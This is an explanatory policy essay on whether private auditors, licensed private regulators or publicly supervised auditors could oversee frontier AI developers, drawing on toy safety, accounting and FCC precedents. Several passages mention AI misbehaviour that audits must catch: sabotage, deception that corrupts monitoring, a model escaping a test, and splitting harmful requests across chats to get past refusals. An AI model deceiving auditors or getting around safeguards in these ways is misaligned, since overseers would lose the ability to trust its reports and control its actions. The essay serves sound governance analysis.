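# Private Auditors and Certifiers as an Alternative to Government Regulation of AI: The Case For and Against

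## What private auditing and certification are, and how they differ from regulation

In an audit, an examiner checks a company's claims, systems or conduct against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Certification is a formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. Private organisations have long done both. By the early 1920s, the American fire-safety tester Underwriters Laboratory was putting its label on more than 500 million products a year (McAllister 2014, *Harnessing Private Regulation*).

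Many current proposals would have private auditors examine frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-rights group in Washington, covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans. Some proposals would add private audits to government oversight, and others would use them in its place.

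### Audit, certificate, accreditation, licence

Much of the vocabulary of auditing and certification comes from two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as gathering relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. Someone has to set those requirements before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what to look for. An expert who tours a factory and forms a general opinion of it has not audited it in this sense. Testing is narrower and means measuring one or more characteristics, such as the lead content of a coat of paint, by a set procedure.

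Certification follows the examination. An outside body reviews the evidence, decides that the requirements have been met, and issues a statement saying so. If the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. Neither document is a legal guarantee by itself, and the body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it.

In accreditation, a higher body recognises that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. That body need not be public, since according to ISO/IEC its authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance. A licence, by contrast, comes from government and permits something that would otherwise be unlawful. A licensed auditor is therefore a private firm that needs government permission to do a certain kind of audit, and the government can withdraw that permission.

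In practice, accreditation and licensing overlap. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, recognises private laboratories to check workplace equipment. A laboratory has to meet both the international standards and OSHA's own policies, and OSHA continues to audit it after recognition.

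### Three kinds of assessor, and a toy train

Suppose a company makes a painted toy train. If the company tests the paint itself, that is first-party assessment. If a chain of toy shops tests a sample before ordering, that is second-party assessment, because the chain has a user's interest in the product. If an outside laboratory that neither makes the train nor plans to buy it does the testing, that is third-party assessment.

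Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a consultant who works on a toymaker's behalf and under its control is a first party, even if the consultant appears independent. A laboratory whose only income is the toymaker's fees can still be a third party, because the definition depends on control and user interest, not on who pays. ISO/IEC use a separate term, impartiality, for freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. Much of the argument over AI auditors concerns firms that would count as third parties but might not be impartial.

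The government's place in this scheme is less settled. ISO/IEC list regulators among the second parties, as representatives of the people who use a product. An archived NIST page, *Learn the Basics*, treats government as a fourth kind of assessor with its own role. That is closer to how most people think of an inspector, and it is more useful for thinking about AI.

Under US federal law, a laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must test every children's product, including toys, against the applicable safety rules, according to CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*. The commission has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide. If the product passes, the manufacturer or importer, not the laboratory, writes the "Children's Product Certificate". In ISO/IEC's strict terms, the certificate is therefore a declaration based on third-party tests. A material change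 to the product requires new tests and a new certificate, and toys in continuous production also need periodic testing.

### From self-certification to government inspection

Regulation, in McAllister's analysis, consists of making rules, monitoring whether people follow them, and enforcing them by correcting deviations. Governments or private actors can do all three, or they can divide the work between them. A private audit by itself covers only the monitoring. The auditor reports that a company has broken a rule, but others must write the rule and act on the report.

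Checking can range from almost wholly private to wholly public. The examples below come from Carnahan and Phelps, except those about toys, which come from CPSC.

| Arrangement | American example | Who examines | Who gives the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Supplier's declaration of conformity | The maker, or someone acting for it | The maker |
| Voluntary certification | Energy Star label for efficient products | Independent private bodies | A private certifier; companies may do without the label |
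| Legally required private audit or test | Children's products | A private laboratory on CPSC's list | The maker, on the strength of passing results |
| Delegated approval | Radio transmitters | A private certifier that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has approved | The same private certifier |
| Direct government inspection | Labelling and packaging of meat and poultry | The Department of Agriculture | The Department of Agriculture |

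Carnahan and Phelps say that self-certification generally suits products whose failure would do little harm, or markets where false declarations carry suitable penalties or bad products can be removed from sale. The FCC, which delegates certification to private bodies, keeps some control over them by requiring them to retest samples of products they have already approved and report the results to it every year. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of nine American auditing regimes, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) write that under the FCC's system private auditors collect and judge the evidence about the devices, while the public body judges only the auditors.

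The table is ordered by who examines and who approves, not by who writes the rules. Energy Star and kosher food certification are both voluntary, but a federal agency owns the Energy Star label, while private bodies set up the whole kosher system.

Private companies already check compliance with many public rules in the United States. McAllister examined eight federal programmes, four for mandatory standards (imported food, children's products, medical devices and telecommunications equipment) and four for voluntary ones. In six of the eight, companies must hire a third party to show compliance. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, based its recommendations on that research. According to its *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), private assessors in such programmes work "in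 the place of regulatory agencies", but the agencies generally cannot or do not hand over their regulatory authority. They rely on the private findings in their own enforcement and remain responsible for the outcome. ACUS adds that some checks may be inherently governmental, which means public employees must do them.

### What "private auditors instead of regulation" can mean

The phrase "alternative to government regulation" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that no statute applies, and AI companies buy certificates because customers, insurers or investors want them. It may mean that government still makes the rules and punishes those who break them, but private auditors replace public inspectors, much as private laboratories test toys. More ambitiously, it may mean that government sets only the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies work out the detailed requirements and check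 companies against them.

These readings give private bodies very different amounts of power. In the toy model, government still decides which rules are binding and delegates only the monitoring, while the ambitious version also delegates much of that decision. A person can reasonably favour one and oppose the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues at length for private auditors of AI companies, but says that auditing complements regulation and does not replace it. The American statutes of 2026 combine these elements in other ways.

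### Six questions to ask of any scheme

A reader therefore can't learn much about a scheme from a label such as "independent audit". CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A reader can find out how a scheme is built by asking six questions, each answered with the toy train as an example.

1. Who writes the standard? For toys, the work is shared. ASTM International, a private standards body, writes the main toy safety standard, which Congress made binding by a law of 2008, while the government itself wrote some of the other rules, such as the limit on lead in paint. Elsewhere the author may be a trade association or even the auditee, meaning the company under audit. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors hold AI developers to applicable regulations and industry best practice, but also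 to the developers' own stated safety policies, and a company that promises little can easily keep its word.

2. Who chooses the auditor? The toymaker does, from the commission's list. CPSC's *Selecting a Third Party Laboratory* advises getting two or three estimates, as with any major purchase. Free choice opens the way to auditor shopping, the search for whichever auditor is most likely to give a favourable report. ACUS suggests that agencies could make auditors disclose conflicts of interest, or make companies change auditor after a certain number of assessments.

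3. Who pays? The toymaker again. ACUS found that regulated companies generally contract with and pay their own assessors in federal programmes. Auditee-pays is the usual name for an arrangement in which the audited company both chooses and pays.

4. What may the auditor see? A testing laboratory sees the samples that reach it, which is enough to measure lead in paint and would be far too little to judge how a factory is run. For AI, Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, ties the independence of an assessment partly to whether the developer controls which systems come under scrutiny, which questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the findings anyone else gets to read.

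5. Who checks the auditor? Accreditors do, and in the toy case the commission also decides which laboratories to accept. ACUS recommends more active oversight, such as re-auditing a number of assessments each year or buying approved products off the shelf and testing them. The chain has to stop somewhere. Accreditation bodies, according to Carnahan and Phelps, attest to their own compliance with the relevant international standard, though bodies of the same kind may also assess one another.

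6. What follows from a bad finding? Without passing results the toymaker has no basis for its certificate, and behind that stand recalls and civil and criminal penalties. In a voluntary scheme the company may only lose a label. If the report goes to the auditee alone, possibly nothing follows, which is why ACUS would have some auditors send their results straight to the agency.

According to ACUS, a scheme needs more rigour and independence when breaking the rules could cause serious harm.

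### What an AI audit would examine

Bogen notes that people who work on AI often treat auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses) and assurance as interchangeable. Stein and colleagues use "audit" broadly, to cover evaluation and monitoring in general. Brundage and colleagues define their terms more strictly. They use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or a company. A frontier AI audit involves both, and requires deep access to the developer's unpublished information.

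Buck Shlegeris, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, objects that this definition combines two jobs that need different skills. One is producing new facts about a model, as the evaluation group METR does when it tests for dangerous capabilities. The other is judging evidence that a company has already assembled, as METR did when it reviewed a report by the AI developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. This matters in practice because a licence to "audit AI" could cover either job, and a firm that is good at breaking into computer systems may be bad at weighing a company's whole case for safety.

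An AI audit can examine a model, a product built on it, or the company behind both. A model audit might test whether the model can help a user carry out a cyberattack. A product audit would also cover the filters, tools and other software around the model, and a company audit would cover security against theft, internal uses of AI, and how managers decide that a system is safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, since a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. They give two reasons why developers' own assessments are not enough. Developers may fail to foresee the risks of what they build, partly because close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts. The company judging whether a system is safe also gains from releasing it early, so safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve it too soon.

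Both reasons are plausible, though several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI and would presumably gain from more demand for assessments. The paper's most concrete evidence is that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found safety problems which developers then fixed before release. Both are government bodies, so their work supports outside scrutiny of AI developers but doesn't show that private firms would do it as well. It also means that the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) slightly overstates its case when it complains that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies picked. CDT points out that building AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure is still notoriously hard,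 and private auditors and government inspectors would have to work with the same imperfect tests.

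## The case for licensed private auditors in place of a regulator

Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) introduced the most ambitious form of private oversight to the AI debate. Under this system, which they called regulatory markets, government sets only the outcomes. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, had developed the general model earlier. Jack Clark worked at the AI developer OpenAI at the time and later co-founded its rival Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate such companies. They circulated a longer version in 2023, and a law journal published the final one in 2026.

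### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments are bad at turning broad aims for AI into requirements that an engineer could follow. They call this the technical deficit and contrast AI with toys. Under Canada's rules, a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written a rule that precise for a "fair" AI system. Statisticians have many measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. The EU's AI Act and NIST's voluntary guidelines instead tell companies to identify and manage their risks, but don't specify how to measure risk or how much is acceptable.

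Governments generally hope that private standards bodies such as ISO will supply the missing detail. Hadfield and Clark object that this creates a democratic deficit, because people who don't answer to voters end up making political choices. They accept engineers setting standards for screw threads or steam boilers, since everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination by a hiring program, and elsewhere in the economy courts and regulators settle such questions. Most members of ISO's technical committees work for companies that will use the standards. The public can't read the standards for free. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

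Clark and Hadfield propose drawing private money and talent into the design of regulation. They report that in 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. A licensed private regulator could raise capital, hire engineers away from AI companies and build tools that a public agency probably wouldn't, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions to check how the bank's AI behaves. If it found a cheaper way to meet the government's targets, it would win customers.

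Hadfield and Clark's own survey of AI law includes a case that complicates this argument. In 2023 China issued a regulation on generative AI, and by 2024 a national standards committee had turned it into numerical tests. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody knows how these tests will affect the quality and cost of AI systems, and that a one-party state can intervene in companies in ways Western governments can't. Still, a state can evidently write specific AI requirements fairly quickly when it wants to. The technical deficit may therefore reflect political choice as well as limits on what governments can do.

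### How a regulatory market would work

Under this scheme, the government first sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve, using its ordinary public procedures. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Private firms and nonprofits then apply for licences to act as regulators, and each must show that its methods achieve the outcomes. The law requires regulated companies to buy regulation from a licence holder, but they can choose which one and switch later. The government keeps measuring the results and can suspend or revoke a licence or attach conditions to it.

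A private regulator of this kind would have far more power than an ordinary auditor. It would write its own requirements, monitor its clients and penalise violations, and government could authorise it to collect fines. A public regulator would still exist, but it would mostly oversee the private regulators and have little direct contact with AI companies.

Clark and Hadfield's worked example in 2019 was adversarial attacks on the AI in commercial drones, in which someone deliberately alters what the system perceives so that it makes a mistake. A pattern painted on a roof might cause a delivery drone to misjudge its landing. Such attacks are easier if the attacker can obtain and study the drone's software. Hadfield and Clark's 2026 version uses drones with facial recognition. Government might set a limit on the likelihood of malicious users gaining access to the software, and might also require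 the drones to recognise people from different demographic groups about equally well.

A private regulator then has to find a way to meet those targets. It might require drone companies to install security features that keep outsiders from discovering how the models work, audit the models' accuracy across groups, and give the public a way to report drones that behave strangely. A rival might be licensed to use quite different methods. Drone companies compare the cost and inconvenience of each regulator and sign a contract with one. The government checks the private regulators by trying to break into the algorithms or data they are supposed to protect. A regulator whose clients prove too easy to attack may lose its licence, and its clients then have to find another regulator.

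Drones are a favourable case because government can stage attacks at any time, repeat them, and compare the results across regulators without waiting for a drone to hurt anyone.

Hadfield and Clark's newer example, reducing the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon, is harder. Government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A licensing agency made up of experts would judge whether each applicant's work "warrants high confidence" that even skilled attackers couldn't get dangerous help from a model. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise their view as they learned more, perhaps adding numerical measures later. At the outset, then, a public panel would be judging private firms' methods, which takes much of the technical expertise that governments supposedly lack.

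Regulatory markets might also help companies that sell in many countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one relies on jury-like panels of people. Each country licenses the ones it trusts. A company could then choose a regulator licensed in every country where it wants to sell, even if those countries have not agreed on a common rule.

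### Ball's case against a single AI agency

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, borrowed heavily from Hadfield and Clark but worried more than they did about government power. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, asks what incentives people would have when working inside a central AI regulator or lobbying it.

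Ball takes seriously the common fear that regulated companies come to dominate their regulator, since officials tend to defer to companies that know far more than they do. But he thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and he worries at least as much about other interest groups. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, universities, banks and media companies. A single agency with authority over frontier models would give all of them one place to lobby for restrictions, which could include requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work. Ball considers such conflicts political and wants elected legislators to settle them openly, but legislators may avoid doing so if they can pass the problem to a technical agency.

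Ball also has practical objections. Overseeing AI will require AI, and public agencies adopt new technology slowly. Congress may also not pay for the work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had bipartisan support, yet the bureau lacks the money to enforce them properly and relies on outdated computer systems. Finally, AI companies may hesitate to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them.

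Ball says that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes have hired capable staff, and he doesn't make the common complaint that government can't hire experts. This considerably weakens the expertise argument for private auditors. His point about money also counts against his own plan, because a legislature would still have to fund a commission capable of investigating private regulators. The commission would presumably cost less than a full regulator, but Congress could neglect it just as easily.

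Under Ball's plan, the commission licenses several private bodies with technical and legal credibility and proven independence from industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards, certifies developers that meet them, and audits those developers once a year. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. The commission has no broad power to make rules. Participation is voluntary for developers, which is the largest difference from Hadfield and Clark's scheme.

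### Protection from lawsuits as an incentive

Ball would attract developers with a legal safe harbour. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims, which are lawsuits seeking compensation for injury or loss, when the harm came from a user's misuse of a model.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to steal people's savings. The victims could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The safe harbour wouldn't apply if the developer's model escaped from a test and committed the fraud by itself. It also wouldn't affect claims under statutes such as civil rights or consumer protection laws.

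Ball justifies this by arguing that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and nobody can sue the phone company because a swindler used the phone. He also thinks courts would handle such cases badly, because judges and juries without special knowledge would write the first AI safety standards one unusual case at a time, and claimants would sue whoever had the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business's use of Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed. Ball adds that only about half of the money paid out in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

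The vaccine programme restricts lawsuits but compensates people in another way, while Ball's plan lacks a compensation fund for victims of AI misuse. He does suggest that lawmakers could limit developers' legal protection to smaller harms, such as those involving less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, courts might presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise, or there might be no protection.

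The incentive also depends on how much developers fear being sued. If courts reject most misuse claims, a certificate will be worth little beyond its effect on a company's reputation. A developer that expects to fail the audit can also stay out. Ball accepts this and presents it as an advantage, because companies' choices would put private governance and ordinary lawsuits to "a kind of market test". But that test would mainly show which system suits developers, and people harmed by AI, who might prefer the other system, would have no say in it.

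### From private regulators to IVOs

Fathom, a philanthropically funded nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, developed these ideas into a model for legislation. It calls the private bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs. In mid-2025, Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* described a wholly voluntary system. A state or the federal government would set safety goals and authorize the IVOs, which would then develop technical criteria and certify the companies that met them. Protection from tort claims was optional, and Fathom hoped that the certificate alone would attract customers.

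Fathom's main argument is that legislatures are slow by design and lack technical knowledge, while IVOs would employ specialists and keep updating their methods. This is a good reason not to write detailed AI tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to prefer IVOs to a public agency, because a legislature could let an agency update the tests too. IVOs have a clear advantage only if agencies are also slow or short of expertise, and Ball's remarks about the safety institutes suggest that this varies.

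The legal reward in Fathom's model has become more modest than the one in Ball's. Fathom now describes two forms, and victims could still win in court under either. With a rebuttable presumption of compliance, a court assumes that a certified product met the required standard until the other side proves otherwise. With evidentiary support, the company can use its certification as evidence in its defence. According to Fathom, Connecticut's pilot programme offers evidentiary support in private lawsuits.

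By June 2026 Fathom no longer wanted the whole system to be voluntary. It argued in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that some dangers are "too high to leave participation optional". It listed cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. For other harms to people and property, it still preferred voluntary certification, rewarded with market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance. It also insisted that IVOs test the models themselves, not just confirm that companies keep their promises.

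This change brings Fathom back towards Hadfield and Clark, who would require companies to buy oversight. It also removes much of the need for a safe harbour where the risks are greatest, because a developer that must hire an IVO by law doesn't need protection from lawsuits as an incentive. That protection would need some other justification.

### Does competition raise standards?

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a workshop held in February 2026, claims that competition among IVOs "drives a race to the top on evaluations". The obvious objection is that an IVO's customers are the companies it examines. When a restaurant serves bad food, its customers notice and go elsewhere. When an IVO misses a danger in an AI model, the developer saves time and money, and other people bear most of the risk. Competition might therefore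 become a race to the bottom, in which developers choose the most lenient IVO and the others have to relax their standards to keep their clients.

Hadfield and Clark warn that private regulators may help their clients cheat, and they cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak public oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They reply that private regulators wouldn't compete on quality, because every licence holder must achieve the outcomes that government has set. Companies would choose between them only on cost and efficiency. Private regulators would also have a motive to expose a rival that was cutting corners.

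If this works, competition makes a given level of safety cheaper but doesn't raise that level, which is government's job. Fathom's race to the top also needs customers, insurers or courts that can tell a demanding certificate from an easy one and reward companies for holding the demanding one.

The reply also assumes that government can measure outcomes before it is too late. This is plausible for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but much less plausible for catastrophes. Suppose that good oversight would keep the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 0.1%, and that a lax regulator lets it rise to 1%. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no disaster is about 99% with the good regulator and about 90% with the lax one. Neither would be likely to have a disaster on its record, although the lax one had allowed ten times the risk. Government would have to rely on indirect evidence,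 such as red-teaming results, which is useful only if the tests track the real danger.

Government must also be willing to revoke a licence. Ball tries to strengthen this threat by having all of a private body's clients lose their legal protection if it loses its licence, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier. He calls this penalty "a blunt instrument", and it could be too blunt to use. If one body had certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials would be under great pressure to find a milder response.

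The small number of frontier developers is a problem for the whole approach. Hadfield and Clark say that overseeing five or ten private regulators should be easier than overseeing a thousand companies, but at the frontier, government might have to supervise nearly as many private regulators as there are developers. They also admit that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators. Ball himself observes that so few firms build frontier systems that the law can keep track of them without a massive expansion of government capacity. This supports regulating frontier AI first, but it supports using a public agency about as well as it supports using private bodies.

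Nobody has yet observed such a market at full size, so the nearest evidence on competition comes from other industries. Panellists at Fathom's workshop said that AI companies' demand for independent assurance was still weak and that venture capitalists were reluctant to invest. Fathom itself wrote in June 2026 that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary certification better than compulsory oversight of catastrophic risks. Yet it later praised the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill about catastrophic risk, for licensing competing verifiers whose licences government could revoke if their work failed in practice. The main improvement Fathom wanted was to give government more ways to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

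## The case for private auditors supervised by a public body

Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would write rules as well as enforce them. Under a more modest proposal, private firms would only examine AI developers. A public body would approve the standards that auditors apply, inspect the auditors' work, and keep the power to act on what they find. The United States already handles company accounts in roughly this way. Accounting firms audit companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines the firms.

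Much of this view goes back to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), in which Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho compared audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health. They found that the systems' designs varied widely. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold the makers and users of algorithms accountable, and that much would depend on the institutions around the auditor. Later proposals differ mainly over what those institutions should be.

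### Auditing a company as well as its models

Miles Brundage and colleagues have published the most detailed version. Ball is among the paper's many contributors, who don't necessarily endorse all of it. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that is a leading advocate of independent AI audits. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

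The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The audits would not cover broader changes to society, such as the effects of AI on the economy.

Besides citing the danger from unreleased models, they argue for auditing the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can give a false picture of its developer. An auditor might find that the main product is well controlled and never see a riskier model that staff use internally. The company might give the model a new tool or loosen a filter after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat might still help when a user spreads the request over several chats. The public product might be secure while the model's weights, the numbers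 that make it work, are stored on poorly guarded servers. A thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards.

Auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of how a company uses its chips could reveal a large undisclosed training run, and interviews could show whether staff follow the written safety procedures. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work at the company's offices or on secured devices. Brundage and colleagues would also have certificates lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change, but nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

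### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary in how much they can establish, and Brundage and colleagues want every report to state how far readers can rely on it. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
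|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months; several versions of one system; some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view inside key systems; decision records; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
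| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams; tamper-evident records; surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

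Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year.

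In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples, and expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought auditors might reach these levels in early and late 2027 respectively with heavy investment, but called both dates uncertain.

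This is a serious limitation. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call this an audit. AAL-2 can catch carelessness, exaggeration and selective reporting of test results, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy a very sceptical outsider when the stakes are very high.

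Government inspectors using the same methods would have the same blind spots. But government can punish companies that lie to auditors and protect employees who report the lie. An audit at the lower levels is therefore worth more when the law provides these penalties and protections.

### The auditor of auditors

Like Hadfield and Clark, Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can keep up with AI. They add that private auditing spreads power, since governments will already control regulation, enforcement and national security policy. But they reject a purely private system, which they fear would decline into "compliance theater".

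One proposal is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would write auditing standards for government to approve, accredit auditors, and inspect their work, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation, or refer serious cases for enforcement. As a nonprofit, it could pay its staff more than a government agency could. To keep any one government or industry from controlling it, several governments could appoint and remove board members, and many of the members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

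The overseer would also have to enforce auditors' independence, which is difficult in such a small field. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer they audit, but let other members of the team keep theirs if they disclose them. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. That would loosen the rule in a market where losing a client would hurt an auditor most. They also called for research into alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors, and hoped for progress by the end of 2026.

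For now, the most developed rules on independence come from evaluators themselves. Brundage and colleagues draw on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members evaluate AI systems. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator might also soften a report for fear of not being invited back. Brundage and colleagues share that worry and ask for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, so Bak-Coleman's criticism applies more to AEF-1 than to their wider plan. It's also a good argument for having a public body approve such rules.

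The AI Evaluator Forum has since set out further conditions in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The letter responded to calls from AI companies for outside evaluators to work inside them. It would exclude any evaluator that a frontier developer owns or governs, that does other significant business with such a developer, or whose pay depends on its findings. A developer could meet all three conditions and still choose and pay its own evaluator.

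Even a perfectly independent auditor needs a demanding standard to apply. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws generally require developers to have a safety policy but say little about what it must contain. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), proposes federal minimum standards for every covered developer's published safety framework, with independent assurance to check compliance. Government would still decide what is safe enough, which is the main attraction of supervised auditing over the private regulators of the previous section.

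### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans in June 2026. Each company would be among the first audited under its own plan, so the plans are better evidence of what large developers will accept than of what would work best.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a law for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review of the risk report, including any disagreement about the level of risk. It could generally publish anything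 else that wasn't confidential, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

Anthropic acknowledges that a mature set of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. It suggests that government explore licensing them and funding them directly or through a common industry fund, an idea that also appears in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Agencies could discourage developers from seeking out lenient evaluators by rating evaluators on criteria such as how rigorously they reason in public, and assigning highly rated ones at random, especially when the stakes are high.

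Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for government to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Under the longer framework, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. It could also act if the developer's or the evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

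Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency, and one of them could undo much of this by preventing the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If a qualified evaluator with good access wrongly concluded that a dangerous model was safe, and the developer agreed, government experts who saw the mistake would have no grounds for stopping the release. The private evaluator would in effect decide, even though the formal power belonged to government. Anthropic offers this limit only as an option, alongside others such as making the agency go to court. It also wants government to build its own capacity to evaluate models, which could eventually replace private evaluators.

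OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes weaker enforcement but a larger role for public testing. Large frontier developers would hire an independent firm each year to audit their compliance, including whether they followed their own safety frameworks. CAISI would certify organisations to carry out separate technical assessments and would receive the results. Once it had enough staff and expertise, CAISI would also have to test the most capable models itself before release.

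CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't approve or block a release. The developer would decide, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline would prevent an overstretched agency from delaying models indefinitely, but it would also let Congress weaken the system just by cutting CAISI's budget.

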